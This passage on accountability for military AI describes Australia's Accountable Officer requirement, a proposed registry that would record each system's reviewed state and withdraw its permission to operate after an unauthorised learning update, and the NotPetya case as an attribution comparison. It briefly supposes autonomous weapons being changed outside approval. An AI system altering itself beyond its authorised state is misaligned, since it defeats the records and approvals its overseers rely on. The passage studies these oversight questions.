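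Australia's defence policy addresses part of the problem by requiring an identifiable Accountable Officer for each function that uses AI, and a record whenever that responsibility passes to someone else. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such records into the technology. A registry would describe each military system's reviewed state and link approvals to named officers. Later checks would detect changes, and a system could lose its permission to operate after an unauthorised learning update. The registry would make it easier to establish who authorised a weapon and whether it had changed, but naming an officer does not prove that the officer knew about a change. The proposal is still a design, and Blycha and colleagues leave its application to lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

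No public trial or inquiry appears to have dealt with harm caused by an unauthorised modification to an autonomous weapon. Such harm may never have occurred, but armed forces may also have kept a case secret or blamed a strike on ordinary error without checking the weapon's settings.

Cyber-attacks are a rough comparison. NotPetya, a self-spreading program released in 2017, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage across 65 countries. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers, on evidence such as reused code and overlapping infrastructure. According to Malik and colleagues, the public record still does not show who authorised the program to spread beyond Ukraine.
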